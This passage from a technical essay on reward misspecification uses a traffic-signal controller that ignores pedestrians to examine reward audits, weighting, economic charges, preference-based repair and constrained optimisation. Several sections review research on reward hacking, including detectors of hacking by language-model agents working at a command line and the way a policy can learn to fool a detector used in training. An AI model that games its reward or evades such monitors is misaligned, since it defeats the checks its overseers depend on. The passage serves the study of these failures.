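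where $P(a)$ and $Q(a)$ are the probabilities that the new and the trusted policy choose action $a$. It is 0 if the policies choose identically and 1 if they never choose the same action. If the trusted policy merges with a probability of 0.9 and the new one with a probability of 0.1, the distance is 0.4. The other measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, also grows as the probabilities move apart. Each detector scores a policy by either the mean or the range of these distances over a run.

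Pan and colleagues compared the detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50 per cent, and a perfect detector reaches 100 per cent.

| Task and fault in the proxy | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
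|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weight | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Highway merge, area too small | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Highway merge, speed for commute time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weight | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task. The two that used the mean did little better than guessing where the policy had learned to stop cars on the ramp. Using the range worked better there and very well on the pandemic task, but poorly where the proxy measured speed in too small an area. An engineer who doesn't know what the proxy omits can't tell which detector to trust.

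The percentages are also based on only a few policies. The pandemic task had six problematic policies and seven acceptable ones, which makes 42 pairs with one of each. A score of 45.2 per cent means the detector ranked 19 of those pairs correctly, and one more correct pair would have raised the score by 2.4 points.

A more basic problem is that distance from a trusted policy measures how unusual a policy is, not whether it is better or worse. If Present is the trusted timing at the junction, a controller that always picks Mild and one that always picks Extreme are both at a distance of 1 from it, so the detector would give the best timing and the worst one the same score.

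Later detectors have performed better, mostly on other kinds of reward hacking. Shihab (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, tested detectors for six kinds of hacking on 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments. Of the episodes they flagged, 78.4 per cent were hacks, and they found 81.7 per cent of all the hacks. The 78.4 per cent figure depends on how common hacking is. Suppose a fifth of the test episodes were hacks. If the same detectors monitored a system in which one episode in a hundred was a hack, about 13 per cent of their alarms would be correct.

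*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) describes a detector that reads records of language-model agents working at a computer's command line. Its AUROC was 94.7 per cent when the records included the agents' written reasoning, but only 62.1 per cent when the researchers removed it. A second version, trained on records without reasoning, reached 76.3 per cent. At a threshold that flagged 5 per cent of honest runs, this version caught 23 per cent of the hacks, while the original, given the reasoning, caught 83 per cent.

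A traffic controller writes down no reasoning, so the lower figures are the better guide to what a detector could do at a junction. Those figures may be too low, since Belenky and colleagues trained a small model on a single laptop, and they cite a much larger language model that reached 91.7 per cent when it judged the agents' actions alone. But the hacks in the data came from agents prompted to hack, and the effects of an omitted cost may be much harder to see.

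Researchers have also begun to build shared tests. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes environments with known exploits built in, so a program can check whether an agent used one. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines 92,761 records from eleven public datasets into one format. Both make it easier to compare detectors, but only on hacks that somebody has already identified and labelled.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) follows Pan and colleagues in treating detection as a search for outliers, here within a group of runs on coding tasks. That approach would struggle at a junction where the controller delays pedestrians in every run, because no run would stand out.

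A good detector could also stop working if designers used it in training. Its score is another proxy, and a policy can learn to score well without becoming any less harmful. Pan and colleagues suggest adding detectors to the training objective, but warn that the policy would then be optimised against them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) raises the same concern about monitoring a model while it trains.

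### Auditing the reward before training

People can find some faults by reading the reward itself. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight "sanity checks" for finding such faults and audited 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They studied ten of these in detail, usually by writing to the papers' authors for information missing from the publications.

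| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | The reward includes hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two outcomes the opposite way from a clear human consensus |
| Risk tolerance | The reward makes a gamble worthwhile that people would refuse |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained policies behave badly in a way that the reward encourages |
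| Missing attributes | The reward leaves out an outcome that people care about |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjusted the reward until the trained policies did well |
| Incomplete description | The paper does not fully state the reward, discount factor, time step or conditions for ending a run |

A reward function that fails any of the checks from reward shaping to learnable loopholes has a fault. Knox and colleagues treat failures on the other checks as warnings that call for a closer look.

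To check how each reward function ranks outcomes, "Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" compares a car that stays parked with one that drives normally and then crashes halfway to its destination. Both returns could be calculated for nine of the ten papers it reviews, and in seven of those nine the crash had the higher return.

Suppose a 10-kilometre trip earns 100 points, spread evenly along the route, and a crash loses 40. A car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 40 = 10 points, while a parked car earns nothing. Raising the penalty to 60 lowers the crashed car's score to −10, so the reward now passes the check that crashing should score worse than staying parked. But one successful trip still makes up for ten of these crashes. Those eleven trips cover 60 kilometres, so a car that crashes every 6 kilometres on average scores the same as a parked car.

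Knox and colleagues made the same calculation for the nine papers. Even under the strictest reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still score as well as a parked car. They note that one of the papers concerned a racing video game, which would be unfair to judge by real-road standards. They also consider the objection that a heavy crash penalty could teach an inexperienced agent never to move. They answer that designers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

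A similar comparison can reveal costs that the reward leaves out entirely, as well as costs it underweights, such as crashes. The engineer imagines two outcomes that differ only in the suspected cost. At the junction, these could be two hours with identical vehicle traffic, where each pedestrian waits 30 seconds in one and five minutes in the other. A vehicle-only reward gives both hours the same return. This check needs no training or data, but somebody has to think of the pedestrians. Knox and colleagues list people whose interests a driving reward might need to reflect, including passengers, nearby pedestrians and cyclists, residents, regulators and wider society.

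All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. Knox and colleagues think this is probably why they saw no catastrophic loopholes in the papers. But designers can only correct behaviour they notice, and harm to people outside the car is easy to miss, so reward faults that cause it may survive until publication.

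Readers could not easily have found the faults themselves. Only one of the ten papers described its learning problem thoroughly. Eight mixed hints about good driving into the reward without separating them from the true goal, and only three of those eight reported the return. Without the return, a reader can't tell whether a car drives badly because the reward is wrong or because training failed to maximise it.

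*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives some reason to doubt that practice has improved since the audit, which covers papers published up to 2020. The review sorts driving objectives into safety, comfort, progress and compliance with traffic rules, and concludes that researchers often formulate them inadequately and do not follow a common standard.

### What a report should contain

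Many of these losses become visible when a report has a separate row for each affected group. The table below uses invented figures to extend the side-road example to 950 main-road drivers, 50 side-road drivers and 100 pedestrians, with all waits in seconds.

| Group | Mean wait, current timing | Mean wait, new controller | Longest wait, current timing | Longest wait, new controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
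| Main-road drivers | 20 | 10 | 60 | 45 |
| Side-road drivers | 40 | 120 | 80 | 400 |
| Pedestrians | 30 | 75 | 70 | 240 |
| Everyone | 21.8 | 20.9 | 80 | 400 |

In a report on drivers alone, the mean wait falls from 21 seconds to 15.5. Including pedestrians reduces the improvement to less than a second. Only the separate rows for each group show that two of the three are much worse off. With those rows, the city might still decide that the change is worth it, but it would know which groups it harms.

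Raeis and Leon-Garcia's results show why it helps to report groups separately. They plotted the waits on a major and a minor road separately and marked the longest wait on each. One older, rule-based controller let more drivers on the major road through without waiting than the other methods did, but it also left more drivers with extreme waits, especially on the minor road.

The longest wait in each group matters because a group's mean can hide the long waits of some members. A single extreme value may be a fluke, so it helps to add a high percentile for each group, calculated over many runs. The report should also give the number of people still waiting when the simulation stopped, since the averages can leave them out.

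Researchers sometimes summarise fairness in a single number. The signal studies that *FairSCOSCA* (2026) surveys use, for example, the standard deviation of delays or the longest delay of any vehicle. Raeis and Leon-Garcia also use Jain's index, which reaches its maximum of 1 when everyone waits equally long. They caution that a high value isn't always desirable. A junction where everyone waits ten minutes would score 1, so an index is useful only alongside the actual waiting times.

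A report also needs to compare the new policy with the base policy on quantities that the reward leaves out. *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes close by reporting pedestrian and vehicle waits separately and comparing a learned controller for street crossings with both ordinary signals and no signals. At normal demand, the average pedestrian waited 2.1 seconds under the learned controller, 5.9 with ordinary signals and 2.1 with none.

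Removing the signals would look as good for pedestrians as the learned controller if the researchers had measured only waits. But they also counted conflicts over right of way between vehicles and pedestrians at the crossings without signals, which rose from 1.8 at half the normal demand to 28.1 at two and a half times normal. They also found that the learned controller switched the lights more than five times as often as fixed-time signals, although its reward neither encouraged nor discouraged switching. Frequent switching may be harmless, but a city would want to know about such a large change before approving the controller.

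To find out how a new controller affects pedestrians, the city has to start timing their waits while the old controller is still running.

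## How is an omitted cost added to the reward, and at what weight?

Once a city has timed pedestrians' waits, its engineers can subtract them from the reward:

$$R_{\text{repaired}} = R_{\text{proxy}} - w\,C.$$

This has the same form as the true reward, but now $C$ is whatever the sensors record and $w$ is a number somebody has to choose. Both will probably be somewhat wrong. The junction example shows how wrong they can be before the controller picks a bad timing.

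### How far off the weight can be

With a weight of $w$, Extreme scores $13 - 12w$, Strong $12 - 4w$, Mild $10 - w$ and Present 4. The controller picks the timing with the highest score.

| Weight used | Timing chosen | Vehicle gain | Pedestrian cost | True net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/8 | Extreme | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| 1/8 to 2/3 | Strong | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 2/3 to 6 | Mild | 10 | 1 | 9 |
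| Above 6 | Present | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The correct weight for pedestrians is 1, but any weight between 2/3 and 6 leads to Mild, so the city loses nothing if the engineers choose a wrong weight in that range. Even a weight of 0.2 recovers seven of the eight units of net value that the city loses by leaving pedestrians out. This tolerance for error may partly explain why most of Pan and colleagues' wrongly weighted proxies did no harm. A weight of 7 is worse than 0.2 because the controller then keeps the old timing, and the city gains nothing from installing it.

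Near a threshold, a tiny change in the weight changes the policy. At 0.66 the controller chooses Strong and at 0.67 it chooses Mild, which cuts the pedestrian cost from 4 to 1. If the correct weight were about 2/3, the choice would hardly affect the total, since both timings would be worth about 9.3. But pedestrians and drivers would notice the difference. Engineers who test the controller at a single weight won't see how close they are to a threshold.

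Discounting can also reduce a weight's effect without anyone changing the weight. If the discount factor is 0.9 and each pedestrian cost enters the reward 20 steps late, a weight of 1 acts like a weight of 0.12. That is just below 1/8, so the controller goes back to Extreme.

### Thirty rewards at one junction

Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton (2020) showed how much the weight can matter in a realistic simulation. In *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control*, they compared 30 rewards for a traffic controller serving both vehicles and pedestrians. They knew of only one earlier reinforcement learning study of such a controller, and it had tried a single reward.

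The simulation modelled a real four-armed junction in Greater Manchester, with traffic levels set from three and a half months of sensor data. The controller could give a green light to north–south traffic, to east–west traffic or to all four pedestrian crossings at once. It could hold any of these greens indefinitely, so it could keep pedestrians waiting for the whole simulation.

Each reward combined a vehicle part and a pedestrian part:

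$$R = a\,R_{\text{vehicles}} + b\,R_{\text{pedestrians}}, \qquad a + b = 1.$$

Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so the pedestrian weight, as used here, is $w = b/a$. Where a reward needed tuning, the researchers tried pedestrian shares of 50, 80 and 95 per cent, which correspond to weights of 1, 4 and 19. The table shows average waits in seconds for the reward that added up waiting times, with vehicles first and pedestrians second in each cell.

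| Pedestrian weight | Normal traffic | Peak traffic | Over-saturated traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 / 41.1 | 14.7 / 110.3 | 28.8 / 228.5 |
| 4 | 8.2 / 28.8 | 14.9 / 54.3 | 30.0 / 113.7 |
| 19 | 8.3 / 19.0 | 16.5 / 19.2 | 31.0 / 20.1 |

With a weight of 1, pedestrians waited five times as long as vehicles in normal traffic and nearly eight times as long when the road was over-saturated. With a weight of 19, their waits stayed close to 20 seconds at every traffic level. This delayed drivers by about half a second each in normal traffic and about two seconds in heavier traffic.

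A weight that looks adequate in normal traffic can therefore fail at a busier time. A correct reward should produce some of this shift. If twice as many drivers benefited from each timing in the junction example, the vehicle gains and the thresholds would both double, and Strong would really be better than Mild at a weight of 1. But if a city does not want pedestrians to wait almost four minutes because the road is full, a weight of 1 does not reflect its aims.

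A reward based on delay gave a more extreme result. It measured how far each vehicle fell below the maximum speed and how long each pedestrian queued. At equal weights in normal traffic, vehicles waited 6.4 seconds and pedestrians waited 849.5 seconds. The pedestrian wait was the same at all three traffic levels. The simulations lasted 30 minutes, so pedestrians who arrived at random times and never got a green light would have waited 900 seconds on average. The controller had practically stopped serving pedestrians, although its reward counted them. A pedestrian weight of 19 cut their wait to 26.2 seconds and raised the vehicles' wait to 7.9 seconds.

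Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton suggest that using different kinds of measure for vehicles and pedestrians may have caused the problem. Heavy discounting of future waits may also have contributed. The controller could make a new decision every 0.6 seconds while it extended a green light. With a discount factor of 0.8, a wait ten decisions ahead, which could be as little as six seconds away, counted for only 11 per cent of its full weight. Stopping the traffic delays vehicles immediately, while much of the benefit to pedestrians comes later. Discounting can't be the whole explanation, though, because the researchers used the same discount factor for every reward.

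The researchers trained ten copies of the controller for each reward and tested only the best one, over 100 runs per traffic level. The runs capture variation in traffic but not in training, so small differences between rewards may be due to chance. Tuning the weights is also laborious, and the researchers warn that weights tuned for one junction do not carry over to another. They preferred rewards based on queue length or average speed, which kept waits short for both vehicles and pedestrians without any tuning. With the queue reward, vehicles waited 7.9 seconds and pedestrians 16.5 seconds in normal traffic.

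They also report that some of these controllers later ran the real junction, so at least some real pedestrians have waited at lights run by a learned policy. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they knew of no city using a learned signal controller. They may have missed this trial or not counted it as a deployment.

### Measuring the cost

If a sensor registers only half of the pedestrian cost under every timing, a weight of 1 acts like a weight of 0.5, and the controller chooses Strong. The engineers can correct this by doubling the weight. An error that grows with the harm is more dangerous. Suppose a camera can see only the front of the crowd, so its reading never exceeds 3. It records costs of 0, 1, 3 and 3 for the four timings. At the correct weight of 1, Mild and Strong both score 9 and Extreme scores 10, so the controller still chooses Extreme, the worst timing.

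Some of the Manchester rewards had a limit of this kind. In one average-speed reward, the pedestrian part stopped changing once pedestrians' total waiting time reached a set maximum. That reward still gave some of the best results in normal traffic, with average waits of 7.6 seconds for vehicles and 16.3 seconds for pedestrians. A limit does little damage if the controller has no incentive to exceed it, which was apparently the case here.

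Rewards based on throughput, the number of vehicles and pedestrians that got through the junction, did much worse. In normal traffic, raising the pedestrian weight from 1 to 4 to 19 increased pedestrians' average wait from 23.6 to 52.0 to 101.1 seconds. One likely reason is that throughput doesn't measure waiting. Apart from discounting, twenty people add the same amount to the reward whether they cross after ten seconds or two minutes. A controller can therefore let a crowd build up and lose very little reward, and a larger weight makes it pursue throughput harder.

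The controller's observations matter as well as its reward. In the Manchester simulation, the controller observed how full each lane was, but for pedestrians it observed only whether someone had pressed the button. The reward could depend on the waits of everyone at the kerb, but the controller couldn't distinguish one person from fifty when it made a decision.

Engineers can also leave people out of the data before training starts. *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* used Wi-Fi logs from phones and laptops to find out where pedestrians walk on a university campus in Charlotte, North Carolina. The researchers wanted to model typical travel, so they excluded devices that appeared on fewer than three days a month, about 12 per cent of the data. This is a reasonable way to remove noise, but if occasional visitors use different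 crossings from students, the simulated crowds will be too small at the visitors' crossings, and changing the weight on pedestrians' waits will not correct that.

### Whose waiting counts?

Suppose a bus with 40 passengers is waiting on a side road while ten cars, each carrying one person, wait on the main road. A reward that counts vehicles gives the cars ten times the weight of the bus, while one that counts travellers gives the bus four times the weight of the cars. The two counts are equally accurate, but they reflect different judgments about whose time matters.

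Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*, trained a controller in a simulation of three junctions on Elgin Street in Melbourne. Every second, the reward subtracts one point for each pedestrian waiting to cross and one for each person in a vehicle moving slower than 5 kilometres an hour. A full bus therefore counts for far more than a car, and a pedestrian counts as much as a driver. The speed threshold is only a proxy for delay, since a car moving at 6 kilometres an hour counts as not delayed.

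Zhang and colleagues compared their controller with two fixed-time plans and seven other learned controllers. In all six scenarios with pedestrians, it had the lowest total delay and the lowest average vehicle delay, but never the lowest average pedestrian wait. In off-peak traffic, it delayed vehicles by an average of 98.4 seconds and kept pedestrians waiting an average of 77.2 seconds. Another controller had an average pedestrian wait of 45.8 seconds but an average vehicle delay of 156.3 seconds. The researchers think their controller favoured vehicles because people in vehicles greatly outnumbered pedestrians.

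Their test of one component supports this explanation. The controller decides how to divide the green time at each junction separately, and makes one decision for the whole corridor about how long the next two phases last together. It therefore doesn't have to choose from a single list of 4.8 million combinations. The researchers retrained the controller without this feature, using the same reward. The table shows average delay per vehicle and average wait per pedestrian, in seconds.

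| Scenario | Vehicles, without the feature | Vehicles, with it | Pedestrians, without it | Pedestrians, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-peak | 129.8 | 98.4 | 51.2 | 77.2 |
| Rush hour | 280.8 | 133.7 | 54.9 | 72.0 |
| Morning school run | 233.7 | 111.4 | 59.7 | 78.1 |

The better optimiser cut total delay by 16 to 47 per cent but made pedestrians wait longer in all three scenarios. This is a success if the city wants to minimise everyone's total delay, but not if it expected equal weights to protect pedestrians. When a reward gives each person the same weight, the larger group's delays add up to a larger total, so a controller gains most by serving that group.

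On the Charlotte campus the balance of numbers was the opposite, with 2,223 pedestrians and only 202 vehicles an hour. The reward in *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* does not simply add up waits. For each group at the main junction, it multiplies the number waiting by the longest wait among them and divides the result by a constant:

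$$Q_{\text{veh}} = \frac{N_{\text{veh}}\,W_{\text{veh}}}{8D}, \qquad Q_{\text{ped}} = \frac{N_{\text{ped}}\,W_{\text{ped}}}{10D},$$

where $N$ is the number waiting, $W$ is the longest wait and $D$ is the number of directions from which traffic arrives. The penalty is then $e^{Q}$ for each group. The researchers chose 8 and 10 by experiment. These constants look like technical details, but they are weights. At the main junction, a waiting vehicle counts for more than a pedestrian who has waited just as long.

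The exponential gives longer waits more weight. Suppose four vehicles are waiting at a junction with four approaches, and the longest wait is 20 seconds. Then $Q$ is 2.5 and the penalty is about 12. If the longest wait doubles to 40 seconds, the penalty rises to about 148. Under a plain sum, a controller can offset one person's very long wait by saving many others a second each. The exponential makes this harder the longer that person waits.

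Poudel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested in *DeCoR* whether this emphasis on the worst waits makes everyone else wait longer. They trained controllers for the same campus road on three rewards: queue length multiplied by the longest wait, a version with a linearly increasing penalty, and the exponential version. Compared with the plain product, the exponential reward cut the longest wait by 32 per cent for vehicles and 18 per cent for pedestrians. It also cut the total wait, by 55 per cent for vehicles and 15 per cent for pedestrians.

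So in this test there was no trade-off between the average and the worst case. But all three rewards already included the longest wait, and none was a plain sum of waits, so the test doesn't show how much the exponential reward increases the total wait compared with simply minimising that total.

The system in the same study controls the signals and also decides where to put the crossings. For the second decision, its reward subtracts one point for each second the average pedestrian takes to reach a crossing and two points for each crossing built. These weights mean that an extra crossing raises the reward only if it saves the average pedestrian more than two seconds. The system settled on four mid-block crossings instead of the existing seven and put them closer to where people wanted to cross. The average time to reach a crossing fell from 89.8 to 73.2 seconds. A reward based only on waits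 at the kerb would not have counted this walking time.

### Did drivers lose when researchers counted pedestrians?

The answer depends heavily on the comparison. The table shows average waits in seconds before and after researchers used a learned controller that counted pedestrians. Zhang and colleagues' figures are for off-peak traffic, and those for vehicles are delays, which include time lost by slowing down. The Manchester figures are for the queue reward in normal traffic.

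| Study | Compared with | Vehicles | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Coordinated fixed-time signals | 139.7 → 98.4 | 315.7 → 77.2 |
| *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning*, double demand | Fixed-time signals | 42.6 → 20.5 | 6.0 → 2.0 |
| Poudel and colleagues | Fixed-time signals | 28.4 → 9.9 | 6.0 → 1.3 |
| Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton | Signals that extend green when vehicles arrive | 10.6 → 7.9 | 38.4 → 16.5 |
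| Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton | Learned controller that ignored pedestrians | 6.4 → 7.9 | 849.5 → 16.5 |

In the first four rows, drivers and pedestrians both gained, though their interests can still conflict. Fixed signals waste a lot of green time on empty roads, and an adaptive controller can divide the time saved between the two groups. The campus and Melbourne plans were both easy to improve on. The campus plan gave each direction of traffic at the main junction 90 seconds of green, although only three or four vehicles a minute used the road at normal demand. The Melbourne plans were timed from vehicle numbers alone and left pedestrians waiting more than five minutes on average.

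To measure how much a pedestrian term delays drivers, researchers would have to train the same controller with and without it. Neither campus study did this, and Zhang and colleagues do not describe any of the learned controllers they compared with their own as trained on a vehicle-only reward. The controller in the last row of the table comes closest. Its reward did count pedestrians, but the controller ignored them and achieved the lowest vehicle waits of any reward in normal and peak traffic. Compared with that controller, the queue reward made drivers wait 1.5 seconds longer each in normal traffic, 2.1 seconds longer at the peak and 5.4 seconds longer when the road was over-saturated. The added wait grew as green time became scarcer, as we would expect from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

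Drivers therefore did lose a little time. In normal traffic, 1,714 vehicles an hour lost 1.5 seconds each, or about 42 minutes in total. Each pedestrian saved almost 14 minutes. If a minute counts the same for a vehicle and a pedestrian, the time saved makes up for the time lost once about three pedestrians an hour use the crossing.

Waiting time is only one of the costs that pedestrians bear. Poudel and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model injuries or people who cross against the signal, and that their simulated sensors detect everyone perfectly. A city could add a term for danger to the reward, but it would then have to choose how to measure danger and how much weight to give it.

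### When the designer does not want to add the cost

The private company that earns money for each vehicle has no reason to subtract pedestrians' waits from its reward unless someone else charges it for them. The English economist Arthur Pigou proposed this kind of remedy in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). The state can tax an activity by the amount of harm it does to other people, so that whoever chooses the activity bears its full cost.

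If the company's income rises in line with vehicle gain, a charge of $t$ for each unit of pedestrian cost turns its reward into vehicle gain minus $tC$. This is the repaired reward with $t$ in place of $w$, so the thresholds are the same. At a charge of 1, the company chooses Mild, pays 1 and keeps 9. The regulator needs only a measure of the cost and a rate between 2/3 and 6. It doesn't have to see the company's code or know how the company trains the controller.

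But the charge changes the controller's behavior only if it is included in the reward. If the company's finance department pays the bill while its engineers keep training with vehicle counts as the reward, the controller will keep choosing Extreme. The charge also gives the company a reason to interfere with the measurement. For example, if the regulator estimates waits from button presses, the company pays less whenever a button breaks.

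The British economist Ronald Coase replied in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the people involved could sometimes settle the matter themselves. Suppose the company has the right to run any timing it likes. Moving from Extreme to Strong would cost the company 1 and save pedestrians 8, so pedestrians could pay the company to move and still be better off. They could also pay for the step from Strong to Mild, which costs the company 2 and saves them 3. They would not pay for the step from Mild to Present, which costs the company 6 and saves them only 1. If pedestrians instead have the right to keep Present, the company could pay them to accept Mild, but not Strong. Both cases end at Mild, and the legal right determines only who pays.

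This works only if bargaining is cheap. Two neighbouring businesses might manage it, but hundreds of strangers who each use a crossing for half a minute can't negotiate with a signal company. Coase knew that bargaining is often too expensive, but he argued that a tax isn't always the answer, because harm depends on what both parties do, and the one who causes it isn't always the one who can avoid it most cheaply. If the city could build a footbridge for the equivalent of 2 units, the company could run Extreme without harming anyone, for a total value of 11 instead of 9. A tax on the company wouldn't lead the city to build the bridge, and the controller wouldn't propose it because it can choose only between signal timings.

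A regulator could also set a ceiling on pedestrians' waits instead of a price, which raises different problems.

### Learning the missing term from comparisons

Sometimes people can see that a policy is bad but can't write down what is wrong with it. The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* can then learn the missing term from an evaluator's choices between runs of the trained policy and runs of a reference policy. A neural network computes the correction $g$:

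$$\hat R = R_{\text{proxy}} + g.$$

If the proxy's only fault is an omitted cost, the ideal correction is $-wC$. The evaluator never has to name $C$ or choose $w$. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the returns of the two runs into the probability that she prefers run 1:

$$P(1 \text{ preferred to } 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat G_1 - \hat G_2)}},$$

where $\hat G$ is a run's return under the corrected reward. The network adjusts $g$ to make the answers she actually gave more probable.

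Many corrections would fit the same answers. If the proxy ranks a bad run above a good one, the network could lower the bad run's score or raise the good run's. The method therefore adds two penalties to the network's training. The first discourages correcting the scores of runs that the proxy already ranks properly. The second applies when the proxy ranks two runs wrongly, and it discourages changing the better run's score, so the network mostly lowers the worse run's score. This suits an omitted cost, because a proxy that leaves out a cost never scores a run too low. The researchers reduce both penalties over time, in case the proxy is wrong in some other way.

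They compared the method with five alternatives, including learning a whole reward from comparisons and staying close to the reference policy. The tests used the highway, pandemic, glucose and tomato-watering tasks, with three training runs per method. After two corrections, the new method beat every alternative in every task except the highway one, where it tied with a method that learned the reward from scratch. By the end, it matched or beat all of them in every task. It also did well in the glucose task, where the proxy does score some good policies too low because they cost more.

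The two penalties explain part of this success. Without them, results were lower and less stable, because the network learned to reward some of the reference policy's mistakes. But when the researchers added the penalties to two other methods of correcting a proxy, those methods still needed more answers to reach the same level, except in the highway task. The method did not need a good reference policy. In a further test, it matched or beat competing methods even with a random one.

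The researchers also prove that once the trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes, compares every possible pair of runs, and judges each run by how far its choices fell short of the best available ones. The simulated evaluator did not meet all these conditions, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the experiments.

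The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound, as the junction shows. Suppose the reference policy is Present and the evaluator always answers according to net value.

1. The controller trains on vehicle gain and chooses Extreme. The evaluator compares it with Present and prefers Present, by 4 to 1. The correction lowers Extreme's score from 13 to below 4.
2. The controller trains again and chooses Strong. The evaluator prefers Strong to Present, by 8 to 4. The proxy already ranks these two correctly, so nothing changes.

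If correcting the score of Extreme doesn't also lower the score of Strong, the repair stops at Strong. Strong is twice as good as Present but worse than Mild, and nobody has compared it with Mild. If Mild had been the reference policy, the evaluator would have rejected both Extreme and Strong. In a real system, the network might lower the scores of both Extreme and Strong because both keep people at the kerb, which could lead the controller to Mild.

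All of this depends on evaluators noticing the harm. Evaluators who watched only the road at a junction would see cars moving freely and might well prefer Extreme. The researchers used simulated answers because they thought it would cost too much to collect so many from experts. Real evaluators would have a hard task, because one run of the glucose simulator covers 20 days of readings and one run of the pandemic simulator covers 192 days of policy. At five minutes each, a single round of 6,241 pandemic comparisons would take one person 520 hours.

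Comparisons do not remove the judgement about weights either, because each evaluator applies her own. Suppose she thinks a unit of pedestrian cost cancels 0.7 units of vehicle gain. If the engineers wrote that weight into the reward, the controller would choose Mild. But when she compares Extreme with Present, she values them at 4.6 and 4, so she prefers Extreme. The proxy also ranks Extreme above Present, so the method leaves the reward unchanged. She would have valued Mild at 9.3, but she can't express that preference unless somebody shows her Mild.

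## What does a limit on the omitted cost achieve?

A city can protect pedestrians by setting a ceiling on pedestrian cost and letting the controller maximise vehicle gain below it. It doesn't first have to decide how much vehicle gain offsets a minute of a pedestrian's time. Somebody still has to choose the ceiling, but a mistake in the ceiling has different effects from a mistake in a weight.

### The constrained problem

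The standard mathematical setting is the constrained Markov decision process, for which researchers usually cite a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define it as an ordinary Markov decision process with one or more extra cost functions, each with its own limit. With a single cost, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

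$J_R$ is the return, $J_C$ is the expected discounted total of the cost, and $d$ is the limit. With a discount factor of 0.9, a city that wants a cost of at most 1 per signal cycle sets $d$ to 10. All limits below are per cycle.

A limit can also apply to the average cost over time, without discounting, and *IPO* (2019) describes both versions. The choice matters for harms that develop slowly, because discounting gives late costs less weight, while an average weights all costs equally.

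The limit removes from the polytope every occupancy measure whose omitted cost is above the limit. Some corner of what remains is still optimal, but it may be a new corner, where the limit cuts an old edge. A policy at such a corner mixes two deterministic policies. At the junction, the best policy for each limit is as follows:

| Limit | Best policy | Vehicle gain | Pedestrian cost | Net value |
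|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Present | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | Present and Mild, half each | 7 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| 1 | Mild | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 2.5 | Mild and Strong, half each | 11 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| 4 | Strong | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | Strong and Extreme, half each | 12.5 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 12 or more | Extreme | 13 | 12 | 1 |

Any limit between 0 and about 8.6 improves on Present. A small error in the limit has a small effect because the mixture shifts gradually, whereas a small change in a weight near a threshold replaces one timing with another. But a limit of 0, which keeps pedestrians no worse off than today, rules out every improvement for drivers.

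A low limit can also work even when the sensor is faulty. With the camera that never reads above 3, a controller with the correct weight of 1 chose Extreme. If the camera's reading is limited to 1, the controller chooses Mild, because Extreme reads 3 and exceeds the limit. With a limit of 3, it would choose Extreme.

### How a limit becomes a price

Most learning methods handle a limit by turning it into a weight that changes during training. They use the Lagrangian,

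$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

where $\lambda$ is called the multiplier. Suppose an opponent chooses $\lambda$ to make $\mathcal{L}$ as small as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can push $\mathcal{L}$ down without end by raising $\lambda$. If the policy respects the limit, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves the return itself. The policy with the best result against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem.

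Both totals are linear in the occupancy measure, so with finitely many states and actions the problem is a linear programme. As long as some policy meets the limit, the optimal value is the same whether the policy or $\lambda$ is chosen first. Training can then fix $\lambda$ and look for the best policy. Since $\lambda d$ is constant, that policy maximises $R - \lambda C$, the repaired reward with weight $\lambda$.

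After each round of training, the program measures the cost and adjusts the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big).$$

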